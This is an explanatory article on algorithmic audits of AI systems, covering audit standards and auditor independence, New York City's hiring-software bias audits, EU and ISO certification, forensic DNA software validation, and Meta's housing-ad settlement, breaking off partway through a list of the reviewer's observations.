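# Algorithmic audits of AI systems: checking a system against a standard, finding what caused harm, and deciding what to fix first

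## What an algorithmic audit is and what it is measured against

An algorithmic audit assesses an AI system, or the practices around it, against stated expectations in order to hold someone accountable. Auditors have examined hiring software, face recognition, advertising systems and social media feeds, and have begun to examine the companies that build the most capable AI models. The name comes from financial auditing and from field tests for discrimination, and people still use it for almost any study of an algorithm.

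Employers in New York City must have a bias audit done on software that ranks job applicants. If the software selects 50 of every 100 men for an interview and 30 of every 100 women, an auditor can ask whether that gap breaks the rule, what caused it, and which of the software's faults the employer should fix first.

These questions need different evidence. The first needs only a count and a threshold. A common yardstick in US hiring is the four-fifths rule, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate. Here 30 over 50 is 60 percent, so the software fails. The count doesn't show the cause. The vendor may have trained the software on the employer's old hiring decisions, or the software may penalize gaps in employment. To find out, someone has to change one of those things and run the software again. Setting priorities also requires judging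 how bad each fault is and how often it occurs. Software can meet the four-fifths rule and still be useless, since picking applicants at random would comfortably meet it over enough applicants.

### The terms

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an "independent assessment of an identified audit target" that compares the target with "articulated expectations" for the sake of accountability. To count as independent, the assessors must be operationally separate from the engineers who built the system, but they may work for the same company. The target must be specific and preferably in real use. A study of a toy model that researchers trained themselves does not count as an audit, but a test of a stand-in sometimes does. For example, auditors of the exam-monitoring product Proctorio tested the open-source software underneath it.

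The auditee is the organisation being audited. The standard is the law, settlement, norm or policy that sets out what the system must do, and a criterion is one requirement of that standard, worded precisely enough that evidence can show whether it is met. For example, "Women's selection rate must be at least 80 percent of men's over the past year" is a criterion, but "The software must be fair" is too vague to be one. A finding is the auditor's conclusion on one criterion, together with the evidence for it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which governs audits of very large online platforms, has the same structure. Auditors reach a separate conclusion on each legal obligation, and their evidence can come from documents, databases, interviews or tests.

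A contributing factor is a feature of the data, model, product or organisation without which the harm would not have happened or would have been smaller. In the hiring example, the 60 percent ratio is a finding, while the old hiring decisions are at most a suspected contributing factor until somebody tests what happens without them.

### What is not quite an audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "assessment" as a general term that covers evaluation, which measures properties of a system or organisation, and verification, which determines whether a particular claim is true. An audit can involve both.

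A capability evaluation measures what a system can do, for instance how many of 100 programming tasks a model completes, without setting a passing score. The same measurement becomes audit evidence if the developer has promised extra security for any model that completes more than 80 tasks, because an auditor can use it to check whether that promise applies.

Impact assessments deal with possible future effects and are more open-ended than audits. Canada requires its public-sector bodies to complete one for automated decision systems. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023) describes the questionnaire, which has 48 questions about risk and 33 about mitigation. The project team answers them itself. An assessment can identify harms that no one has yet written a criterion for, which an audit is poorly suited to do.

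In red teaming, people act as adversaries. A red team might spend a week trying to get a chatbot to reveal another customer's data. One success proves that the failure is possible, but because the team was trying to cause it, the team's success rate is a poor guide to how often ordinary users will encounter it.

An incident investigation starts from harm that has already happened and works backwards to find the cause, as the US National Transportation Safety Board does with crashes of self-driving cars. That cause may not break any rule.

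In practice the labels "audit" and "impact assessment" overlap. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives a study of Facebook's role in Myanmar as an example of a third-party audit. Facebook commissioned that study from the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility in 2018, and it was titled a human rights impact assessment.

### Four kinds of standard

The four kinds of standard differ mainly in who writes them and how much the wording leaves open.

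- Law binds everyone in its scope, but legislators tend to write broadly. The EU Digital Services Act, for example, obliges very large platforms to assess and reduce risks to society, and somebody then has to turn "assess" and "reduce" into criteria. Under the Commission's regulation the auditors do this partly from the indicators and benchmarks that the platform itself uses, so the auditee has a hand in the yardstick even here.
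- A court settlement binds only its parties, who can negotiate exact numbers. Meta's settlement with the US Justice Department over housing ads set numerical limits on how far the audience that saw an ad could differ from the audience eligible to see it.
- Technical and management norms come from standards bodies. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) list such norms among the things an auditor can measure against, beside legal requirements and an organisation's own policies. A management norm mostly concerns whether the organisation has a working process for handling risk. A company could have an excellent process and still ship a biased model.
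- A company's own published policy can fill the gap where no law exists. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check AI developers against their stated safety and security policies, as well as against regulation and industry best practice. The obvious weakness is that the company wrote the policy and can rewrite it.

Four UK regulators concluded in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *Auditing algorithms* (2022) that an audit without an agreed standard "cannot provide assurance, only advice". A company can also pick a standard that it knows it will meet. Raji and colleagues mention Clearview AI, a face recognition company that advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups under a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. The legal actions against Clearview concerned where it had got the photographs rather than its accuracy.

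### Who does the auditing

An internal auditor is on the staff of the organization being audited. A contracted auditor is an outsider whom the organization hires. A fully independent auditor has no contract with the organization. Journalists, academics and campaign groups usually work this way, and so does a regulator using its own powers.

Official terms blur these positions. EU law uses "independent audit" for work by an organisation that the platform has contracted, whereas Birhane and colleagues class such auditors as internal because of that contract. In the older convention of first-, second- and third-party audits, a second-party auditor acts for the customer, such as a city checking the face recognition software it is about to buy. Asking who chose the auditor, who pays, and who decides what the public gets to read is more useful than relying on these labels.

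Auditors who work closely with the organization they audit generally get more access but have less freedom to report what they find. Raji and colleagues point to the consultancy ORCAA's audit of HireVue, a seller of hiring software. HireVue controlled publication, which hurt the reporting of the results. Independent auditors can publish what they like, but they struggle to get information and may face retaliation from the companies they study.

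Outside auditors sometimes notice what official testers have missed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested commercial face recognition, but before 2019 it did not measure differences between demographic groups. It did so only after *Gender Shades*, an outside audit associated with the Algorithmic Justice League, and found that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. Its earlier tests could not detect this difference because they had no criterion for it.

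### From housing tests to platforms

The independent tradition of auditing began before audits of computer systems. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021) recount in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* that US civic groups and researchers worked together to document racial discrimination in the 1940s and 1950s. Civil rights statutes did not yet exist, so the groups could use the results only to persuade. In the 1970s the Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large in-person studies in which testers as alike as possible except for race posed as home seekers, and researchers compared how agents and landlords treated them.

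Later researchers often worked by mail. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements, sending each employer four résumés with names that suggested Black or white applicants. Résumés with Black-sounding names got markedly fewer callbacks. Because the researchers controlled what differed between the résumés, they could attribute the gap to the names with some confidence.

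That control limits what a study can measure. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 such employment studies. Only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer, and the review found substantial further discrimination after the callback. An audit that covers only the résumé-ranking software likewise misses any discrimination later in the hiring process.

In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed applying the method to internet platforms. Their opening case was SABRE, American Airlines' flight reservation system. Travel agents noticed that the first result was often an American flight, even when it was longer and more expensive than the alternatives. The airline's president told Congress that the airline had built the system to give its own flights this preference. In 1984 regulators required the airline to disclose its ranking criteria.

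Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosure would be enough for newer systems, whose behaviour depends on personal data as well as code. They set out five designs. Researchers can read the code, ask users what the platform showed them, send it automated queries, create fake accounts that pose as users ("sock puppets"), or recruit real people as testers. Asking users and sending queries can reveal a pattern, but with no manipulation or random assignment the cause stays uncertain. Fake accounts and recruited testers allow the researcher to vary one characteristic at a time, as in the résumé study. The paper favoured recruited testers, largely because US computer crime law seemed likely to catch fake accounts. (The Wall Street Journal used fake accounts anyway in 2021, when it set 100 bots to watch TikTok and recorded what the app recommended.)

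The move to platforms also changed whom an audit was about. A housing study estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, so no single landlord mattered much, whereas a study of Google's search ranking is about one company, which is likely to push back.

### The five-stage internal audit

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and co-authors propose that companies audit their own AI systems before launch, using their own list of ethical principles as the standard. They illustrate this with two projects at an imaginary consultancy, a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles and a tool that screens reports of child abuse.

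The first stage is scoping. Auditors read the product's requirements, confirm which principles apply, and write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment, which includes how severe the harms could be. They hardly work with the system itself at this stage. The photo booth looks harmless at this point, but an error by the screening tool could lead to a child's death or a family being separated needlessly.

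In the mapping stage, auditors work out who built what and how the parts fit together, partly by interviewing engineers. They also begin a failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method for listing the ways a system can fail and scoring each one. For the photo booth, one possible failure is that it excludes autistic customers or people from cultures where one doesn't smile for a photograph.

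During artifact collection, the auditors check that the developers have documented the model and its training data, and they may have to write missing documents themselves. For the smile detector, the data sheet shows that about 78 percent of the faces in the training set belong to people aged 45 or under, which gives the auditors something specific to test.

The auditors test the system according to the priorities set in the failure analysis. For the photo booth, they make images meant to confuse the detector. For the screening tool, they run varied family profiles and look for learned associations with race or income. They then rate each risk high, middle or low by combining its likelihood with its severity.

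In the last stage, reflection, the auditors compare the results with the principles from the first stage. They agree on a plan of repairs with the engineers, compile a file of the project's key decisions, and write a summary report. The consultancy might retrain the smile detector on more varied faces and leave the automatic trigger off unless the customer opts in. It might cancel the screening tool.

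Both projects are invented, so the paper shows how such an audit would run but offers no evidence that one works. It also raises, but does not answer, the hardest practical question, which is how close to parity a model's performance across groups must be. Until someone settles that, auditors can discuss a principle such as "justice" but cannot report findings against it. Because the process is designed for products that have not yet launched, it is much more useful for checking compliance and setting priorities than for tracing the cause of harm that has already occurred. The paper also acknowledges that internal auditors share an interest with the company.

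Auditing has since expanded beyond companies' internal reviews. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) describes a seven-stage scheme that Victor Ojewale and co-authors published in 2024 after interviewing experts and reviewing 435 audit tools. The scheme begins with discovering that a system exists and whom it might harm, and it covers collecting evidence when the company won't open its systems. It ends with communication and advocacy, whereas the 2020 process ended with a report to the company's own leadership. Over the same period, the EU made yearly audits compulsory for the largest platforms.

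Brundage and colleagues argue that auditing a single product is no longer the right approach for developers of the most capable models. A model can cause harm without being released to the public if it is stolen or used inside the company, so they want outside auditors to examine security, internal use and how managers make safety decisions. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that assess AI developers and stand to gain from the growth in auditing they recommend. Even so, Brundage and colleagues rate the best current outside assessments at only the lowest of their four levels of assurance. They also propose that audit conclusions expire automatically when the conditions behind them change, because a developer can alter a model within days of the auditor's visit.

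## Turning a standard into tests

Suppose a city wants hiring software not to disadvantage applicants because of their race or sex. Before an auditor can test for that, somebody has to decide exactly what the software must do (the criterion), what to count (the measure), how big a gap is too big (the threshold), which applicants to include (the sample), and what to conclude when the evidence is thin or incomplete (the decision rule). Any of these choices can turn a fail into a pass, and legislators often leave most of them to others.

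### One requirement, worked through

Take software that screened 200 men and 200 women last year and put 90 of the men and 60 of the women forward for interview. The criterion might be that it must put women and men forward at similar rates. The usual measure is the impact ratio, which divides a group's selection rate by the highest group's rate:

impact ratio = (60 / 200) ÷ (90 / 200) = 0.30 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 0.67

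US auditors mostly use the four-fifths rule, which sets the threshold at a ratio of 0.8. This software falls below that and would have had to put forward 72 women to reach it. As Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues explain in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), the rule is not the legal standard for discrimination, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, calls it "merely a rule of thumb". A ratio of 0.67 is therefore a reason to investigate, but an employer with a ratio of 0.85 could still be discriminating.

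The result depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If the employer then hired 30 men and 30 women, the impact ratio for hires is 1.0 and the same employer passes. Both counts are legitimate, but the count of hires reflects the interviewers' later decisions as well as the software's selections.

Sample size matters too. An auditor who saw only 20 men and 20 women, with 9 men and 6 women selected, would also get 0.67, but chance alone often produces a gap like that even when software treats both groups alike. With 200 people in each group, chance would produce a gap this large in only about two of every thousand audits. A sensible decision rule therefore can't rely on the 0.8 threshold alone. For example, the auditor might fail the software only when the ratio is below 0.8 and chance is an unlikely explanation, and report "cannot tell" when there are too few applicants.

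### The criterion audit

In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam and colleagues (2024) turned this kind of reasoning into a general procedure modelled on financial auditing. In their "criterion audit", an independent outsider determines whether a system meets every criterion of a law or other standard.

The auditor first uses a questionnaire or interviews to learn how the system works and which parts of it the standard covers. The auditee then submits documents for each criterion, and the auditor forms an initial opinion. Next, the auditor checks whether the evidence is true, for instance by watching an employee rerun the bias calculation. The auditor then publishes a report that gives a result for each criterion and an overall outcome, and the system receives a certificate recording whether it passed or failed.

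An auditor can also test the system directly instead of checking the auditee's own tests. Lam and colleagues think direct testing guards better against rubber-stamping, while checking documents is cheaper for companies that already have an internal audit team and many systems to audit.

For New York City's hiring law, they chose to check documents and wrote 14 criteria. Eight cover disparate impact analysis, where disparate impact means a markedly lower selection rate for some groups, whatever the employer intended. The employer must define the tool, the dataset, the demographic groups and the favourable outcome, and disclose the impact ratios. Three more cover whether somebody in the organisation is accountable for bias and does the job. The last three require a risk assessment.

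The law requires only the statistics. Lam and colleagues added the other criteria because a risk assessment can change what the auditor should count. In their example, recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of results. An auditor who learns this can ask whether the impact ratio accounts for page position.

None of the 14 criteria sets a minimum impact ratio, because the law has no minimum for the auditors to enforce. Software with a ratio of 0.3 could pass if the employer had calculated the figure properly and disclosed it. All the authors work for BABL AI, a company that sells these audits, and they acknowledge that little stops an auditor from making an audit easy to pass, or an employer from shopping around for such an auditor.

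### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing Local Law 144 on July 5, 2023. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the law prohibits employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices. The auditor must report impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

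When a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample. This measure is precise, but it can miss disparities at the cutoff the employer actually uses. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and half of each group scores above the median, the published audit will show an impact ratio of 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 200, and those are 140 men and 60 women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.43.

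An employer whose ratio is 0.67 complies by publishing that figure. Publication was meant to help job seekers avoid biased employers, and to push companies towards fairer tools through embarrassment and the risk of a federal case. But the same risk gives an employer with a poor ratio a reason not to publish it. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination suit could cost far more.

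The employer also has considerable control over whether the law applies. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. An employer that tells its recruiters to weigh the score equally with the résumé could therefore treat itself as exempt, even if another employer using identical software is covered. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, add that under the rules the auditor largely decides how to get access to the algorithm, which evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

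### What the published audits contain

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents in October and November 2023. Most of the employers were drawn from companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates. The students searched as a job seeker would, spending up to half an hour on each employer, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, they found 14 reports and 12 notices.

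An employer with no report may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool is out of scope, or may have put the report somewhere the students didn't look, so we can't conclude that 95 percent of employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that violate the law, because they can't tell which employers it covers. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

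In the reports that employers did publish, only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Wright and colleagues suspect that employers with bad results didn't publish them, though they can't prove it from the published reports. In a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many tools, perhaps most, break the four-fifths rule. Several audit firms had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios in two demographic areas before the students began searching.

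Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53 percent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This conflicts less with the earlier figure than it seems to, because each audit contains many ratios and is counted if even one is low. The collection was also larger and more recent. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, and none from comparisons by sex alone.

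The law defines an impact ratio as a group's rate divided by the highest group's rate, so the ratio can't exceed 1. Yet 54 percent of the audits had a ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If *n* known members of a group applied, *s* of them were successful, and *x* applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate lies somewhere between

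*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

on the assumption that all the unknown applicants belong to that group. Add 100 unknown applicants to the example above, and the women's rate could be as low as 60/300 (20 percent) or as high as 160/300 (53 percent). Against the men's 45 percent, the impact ratio could be anything from 0.44 to 1.19. Of the published ratios for which the researchers could do this calculation, 70 percent might really have been below 0.8. That is an extreme case, as they say themselves. When they assumed that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28 percent.

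The law also allows auditors to pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose four other employers each selected 90 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women. Adding their data to that of the employer in the example gives selection rates of 420/1,000 for women and 450/1,000 for men, a ratio of 0.93. All five employers could post that figure, including the one whose own ratio is 0.67. When there is too little real data, auditors may use test data, and some generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, which can't show how the tool treats real applicants.

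Two of the paper's six authors work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination, but the team published its data and code, so others can check the counts.

### Whether anyone checks

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that DCWP had reviewed the bias audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75 percent of the calls never reached DCWP. Such failures matter a great deal when an agency waits for complaints before it acts.

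DCWP's staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and agreed to interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools where appropriate.

Enforcement may be about to change. As of mid-2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no action DCWP had taken under the law. The law firm WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), written in November, describes an agency with a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a division for data-driven investigations. It lists algorithmic decision-making among the agency's priorities. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

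### Certifying the management instead

Local Law 144 requires auditors to measure an outcome. Other standards cover how an organisation runs itself. The best known of these for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews an organisation uses to govern its AI work.

A certificate means that a certifier examined this management system, within a stated scope, and found that it met the requirements. The employer in the example could therefore hold a certificate while its impact ratio was 0.67, if it had assessed the risk of bias, put somebody in charge of it and kept records of what that person did. A company without these arrangements might have a ratio of 0.95 this year but not notice when it falls.

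ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for certification bodies, including what their audit teams need to know. This partly addresses a complaint by Lam and colleagues, who found that algorithm auditors mostly learned on the job. But the standard covers only auditors of management systems, and there is no equivalent for the people who calculate impact ratios under Local Law 144.

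The EU AI Act also relies heavily on process. Providers of high-risk AI, which includes systems used in areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement, must put each system through a conformity assessment before selling it. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025), the provider needs risk management, data governance, technical documentation and logs of how the system performs. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark that also appears on toys and electrical goods, and registers the system in an EU database.

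A notified body, which is an independent organisation designated by an EU member state, assesses some systems, notably in biometrics. For most other uses on the Act's high-risk list, including hiring, the provider assesses its own system under Article 43. A CE mark on hiring software therefore usually means that the vendor did the assessment.

The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and its duties apply in stages. It sets no numerical threshold like the four-fifths rule, so someone else must supply the thresholds. Verma and colleagues point out that the Act treats explainability as essential but gives no specific rules or techniques for achieving it.

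### DNA software that passed

A study from criminal forensics traced the effects of loose wording throughout a standard. Probabilistic genotyping software helps laboratories interpret DNA, often from several people. An analyst enters a sample from the crime scene, the suspect's profile and an estimate of how many people's DNA is in the sample. The software returns a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is if the suspect contributed to the sample with how probable it is if somebody else did. Before using the software in real cases, a laboratory must run a validation study, which is in effect an audit. Since 2020, a US standard called ASB 018 has set out what the validation study should cover.

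In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) extracted every instruction in ASB 018 that contains the word "shall" and compared five published validation reports with the list. The reports ran to more than 280 pages, came from four laboratories and all concerned one product, STRmix. Where an instruction was ambiguous, the researchers took the reading most favourable to the laboratory. All five reports complied on that basis. The researchers then worked out from the standard and its factsheet what the standard's writers wanted a validation study to achieve, and assessed how far the laboratories had achieved it.

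The main purpose was to set limits on use, so that laboratories would know which types of DNA sample the software could handle reliably. None of the five reports set such limits by type of sample. Courts use such limits, and in two federal cases judges excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had validated. But ASB 018 says only that validation determines "limitations", without defining the word or telling laboratories to write any down.

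The analyst's estimate of the number of contributors strongly affects the result, and analysts often get it wrong. In one of New York City's reports, they underestimated it in 25 of 40 five-person samples. But when the laboratories in Palm Beach and Maryland measured the software's errors, they gave it the true number, which an analyst in a real case doesn't know. ASB 018 allows this because it covers accuracy and the analyst's inputs in separate requirements. A laboratory can measure accuracy with correct inputs, separately show that the likelihood ratio changes when the inputs change, and never find out how often the software gives a wrong answer with the inputs analysts actually choose.

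The laboratories also seldom said in advance what would count as a bad result. Maryland found false-positive rates of up to 1.3 percent and false-negative rates of up to 16 percent, and concluded that the software had performed as expected. A New York report described some false positives as "not a failure of STRmix". To test precision (whether repeated runs give similar answers), Maryland used a single four-person sample, while New York's later study used eight samples with two to five contributors. Both satisfy the standard, which requires only "sufficient" studies.

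The study shows what the standard permits, which may differ from what an official assessor would accept. Three of the reports were older than the standard, and only Maryland's claimed to follow it. Five reports are also a small sample, since the makers of STRmix say that 91 US laboratories use the product. Two of the researchers regularly testify as expert witnesses in cases involving such software. Even so, it is telling that laboratories could have met the standard with studies they finished before it existed. Compliance also matters in court, where one federal judge counted it in favour of admitting the software's evidence.

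### Repairing a criterion

Vague wording is the easiest fault to fix. Jin and colleagues recommend that a standard specify who must do each task, the minimum required, and which earlier steps the task depends on. ASB 018 directs laboratories to "consider" the effect of misjudging the number of contributors. A stricter version, which a laboratory could fail, might read: "The laboratory's own analysts shall estimate the number of contributors in at least 30 samples of each type the laboratory accepts. The laboratory shall report the resulting error rates. It shall not use the software on any type of sample whose false-positive rate exceeds a limit the laboratory published before testing."

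People usually object that detailed rules stop experts from using their judgement. That objection has some force against the figure of 30, which is arbitrary and might be hard on a small laboratory. It applies much less to the last clause, under which the laboratory can set its own limit as long as it does so before seeing the results.

A wrong measure can be harder to spot because the criterion itself may be clear. Auditors can avoid choosing one by starting from the decision that affects people. For hiring software that scores applicants, they would count who passes the cut-off the employer actually uses, even though this makes audits of the same product harder to compare.

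If Local Law 144 set a pass mark of 0.8, readers would know what a ratio of 0.67 meant and employers would know what to fix. But an employer with a ratio of 0.78 could look for a different time period, set of pooled data or definition of "selected" that raised it to 0.8. A pass mark works better when the measure and the data are fixed first. Meta's settlement over housing ads, which has numerical targets for how ads reach different groups, at least fixes the measure in advance.

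An auditee that gets to decide whether a standard applies to it can avoid the audit, however the standard is worded. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to file their audits with the enforcing agency, which would publish them in one place. This would save researchers hundreds of hours of searching, but the collection would omit employers that had declared themselves exempt. To identify them, the city would have to make employers report which hiring software they use and why they think the law doesn't cover it.

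## Worked example: Meta's housing ads and a court settlement

Suppose a landlord in Chicago pays Meta to advertise an apartment to every adult within 15 miles. Most of those adults will never see the ad, because Meta's software shows it to the people it predicts are most likely to click. If those people are mostly white, many Black people nearby won't learn about the apartment, even though the landlord never excluded them.

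The US Justice Department sued Meta over its housing ads in June 2022. The settlement set numerical limits on how skewed a housing ad's audience may be, so an auditor can use arithmetic to check whether Meta complied. Meta met every limit in 2024, but outside researchers found that the system it built to meet them also made ads reach fewer people.

### The complaint and the settlement

The Department of Housing and Urban Development investigated Meta, charged it with discrimination, and referred the case to the Justice Department. According to the Justice Department's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, the complaint alleged that Meta's housing ads discriminated by race, color, religion, sex, disability, familial status and national origin, which the Fair Housing Act forbids. It also alleged that the algorithms that determined who saw an ad relied partly on those characteristics.

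A federal court approved the settlement on June 27, 2022, six days after the department filed the complaint. Meta had to pay a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act at the time. For housing ads, it stopped using Special Ad Audience, a tool that found users who resembled other users. It also agreed not to offer housing advertisers targeting options that directly describe or relate to the protected characteristics.

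These changes don't help with the landlord's ad, which already targets everyone nearby. To deal with delivery, Meta agreed to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which adjusts an ad's bids while the ad runs so that the people who see it more closely resemble everyone eligible to see it.

The two sides agreed on compliance targets in January 2023, after Meta had built the system. The targets, such as 91.7 percent and 56.8 percent, look more like estimates of what the system could achieve than a judgement about how much disparity the law allows. According to the department's announcement, *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, the VRS would operate on all housing ads and the court would oversee compliance through June 27, 2026. Meta had to report regularly, and an outside reviewer had to verify each report.

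The targets cover only sex and estimated race or ethnicity, although the complaint also concerned disability and familial status. Meta could therefore meet every target while its ads consistently failed to reach disabled people or families with children.

### How the system changes who sees an ad

Each time a user could see an ad, Meta holds an automatic auction among the ads aimed at that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that ranks them:

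total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click the ad. The quality score depends on the ad's text and images. Meta's software usually sets the bid too, since most advertisers only give Meta a budget.

Suppose the landlord's bid for one user is 10, the predicted chance of a click is 2 percent and the quality score is 0.05. The ad's total value is 10 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.25, so the ad loses to a rival worth 0.28. If the VRS multiplies the bid by 1.2, the ad's total value rises to 12 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.29, and the ad wins. A multiplier below 1 lowers the ad's value, which is useful when a group is already seeing too much of the ad.

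A machine learning model chooses whether to raise or lower the bid. It receives a numerical summary of the user and the latest measurement of how far the ad's audience has drifted, but not the user's sex or race. Its training rewards adjustments that shrink the drift. The advertiser never learns what the system did to the bids or what that cost.

### Measuring the gap

The eligible audience consists of everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta in the past 30 days. A group's eligible ratio is its share of all the ad impressions (individual showings of an ad) that this audience received in those 30 days:

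eligible ratio = impressions received by the group's eligible members ÷ impressions received by the whole eligible audience

People who use Facebook or Instagram heavily therefore count for more. If an audience is half men and half women, but the women saw 5.5 million ads last month and the men saw 4.5 million, the eligible ratios are 55 percent for women and 45 percent for men.

The delivery ratio is the group's share of impressions for the ad being examined. If the landlord's ad appears 1,000 times, 380 times to men and 620 times to women, the delivery ratios are 38 percent and 62 percent.

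Variance, which here has nothing to do with the statistical measure of the same name, is half the sum of the absolute differences between these ratios:

variance = ½ × (|45% − 38%| + |55% − 62%|) = ½ × (7% + 7%) = 7%

This is the share of impressions that would have to move between groups for the ratios to match. In the example, 70 of the 1,000 impressions would have to go to men instead of women. The formula halves the sum because the sum counts each misplaced impression twice, as one too many for women and one too few for men. At 7 percent, the ad meets the settlement's 10 percent limit but not the 5 percent limit.

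The calculation for race uses four groups: African American, Hispanic, white and other. Meta doesn't store its users' race, so it estimates race from surname and local area using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). For each surname in each area, BISG gives a probability for every group, and Meta assigns the user to a group whose probability reaches 50 percent.

Because variance adds up impressions across groups, it can hide a large shortfall for a small group. Suppose the eligible ratios are 60 percent white, 18 percent Hispanic, 12 percent Black and 10 percent other, and the ad's delivery ratios are 69, 18, 3 and 10 percent. The variance is 9 percent, so the ad stays within the 10 percent limit, although Black users received only a quarter of the impressions that would match their eligible ratio. The impact ratio that auditors use for hiring software would be about 0.22 here, below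 the four-fifths threshold.

### The targets and the results

The settlement measures compliance by coverage, the percentage of housing ads in a four-month period whose variance is no more than 5 or 10 percent, so not every ad has to stay within the limits. Ads with fewer than 300 impressions don't count.

The consulting firm that reviews Meta's reports published its fifth review in October 2024. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives these figures for May to August of that year:

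| Variance limit | Target, ads with at least 300 impressions | Achieved | Target, ads with more than 1,000 impressions | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, within 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, within 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, within 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, within 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta beat all eight targets, by between 3.4 and 8 percentage points. But more than a third of the ads with at least 300 impressions exceeded the 5 percent limit for race, and about one in six exceeded the 10 percent limit. The targets don't restrict how far an ad can exceed a limit, so an ad with a variance of 30 percent counts the same as one with 11 percent.

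### What Guidehouse checked

Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer, the Justice Department agreed to the choice, and Meta pays the firm. For each housing ad, Meta gives Guidehouse a coded identifier, the impressions for each group in the eligible and actual audiences, and Meta's own calculation of the variance.

Guidehouse recalculated the variance of every ad from these totals, then calculated the coverage. Its results matched Meta's to a tenth of a percentage point on all eight measures. This shows that Meta did the final calculations correctly. But if Meta had credited impressions to the wrong group earlier, both firms would have reached the same wrong answer.

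To check the earlier steps, Guidehouse needed data on individual users, which it couldn't get for the real ads. Meta keeps only a sample of each eligible audience because of storage limits. Guidehouse therefore created synthetic users and housing ads covering ten days, with an average of about 9.9 million users a day. Meta ran this data through its process 30 times, and Guidehouse compared the output with its own calculations. The two firms' counts of users in each racial group differed by at most about 0.02 percent. This is good evidence that Meta's procedure works as Meta describes, but the test can't reveal errors in the real impression counts used as input.

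Guidehouse made six observations, the first four from the synthetic data and the last two from the real data:

1. Meta's sampling behaved like random sampling. Women made up about 56.66 percent of the invented audience and of both firms' samples.
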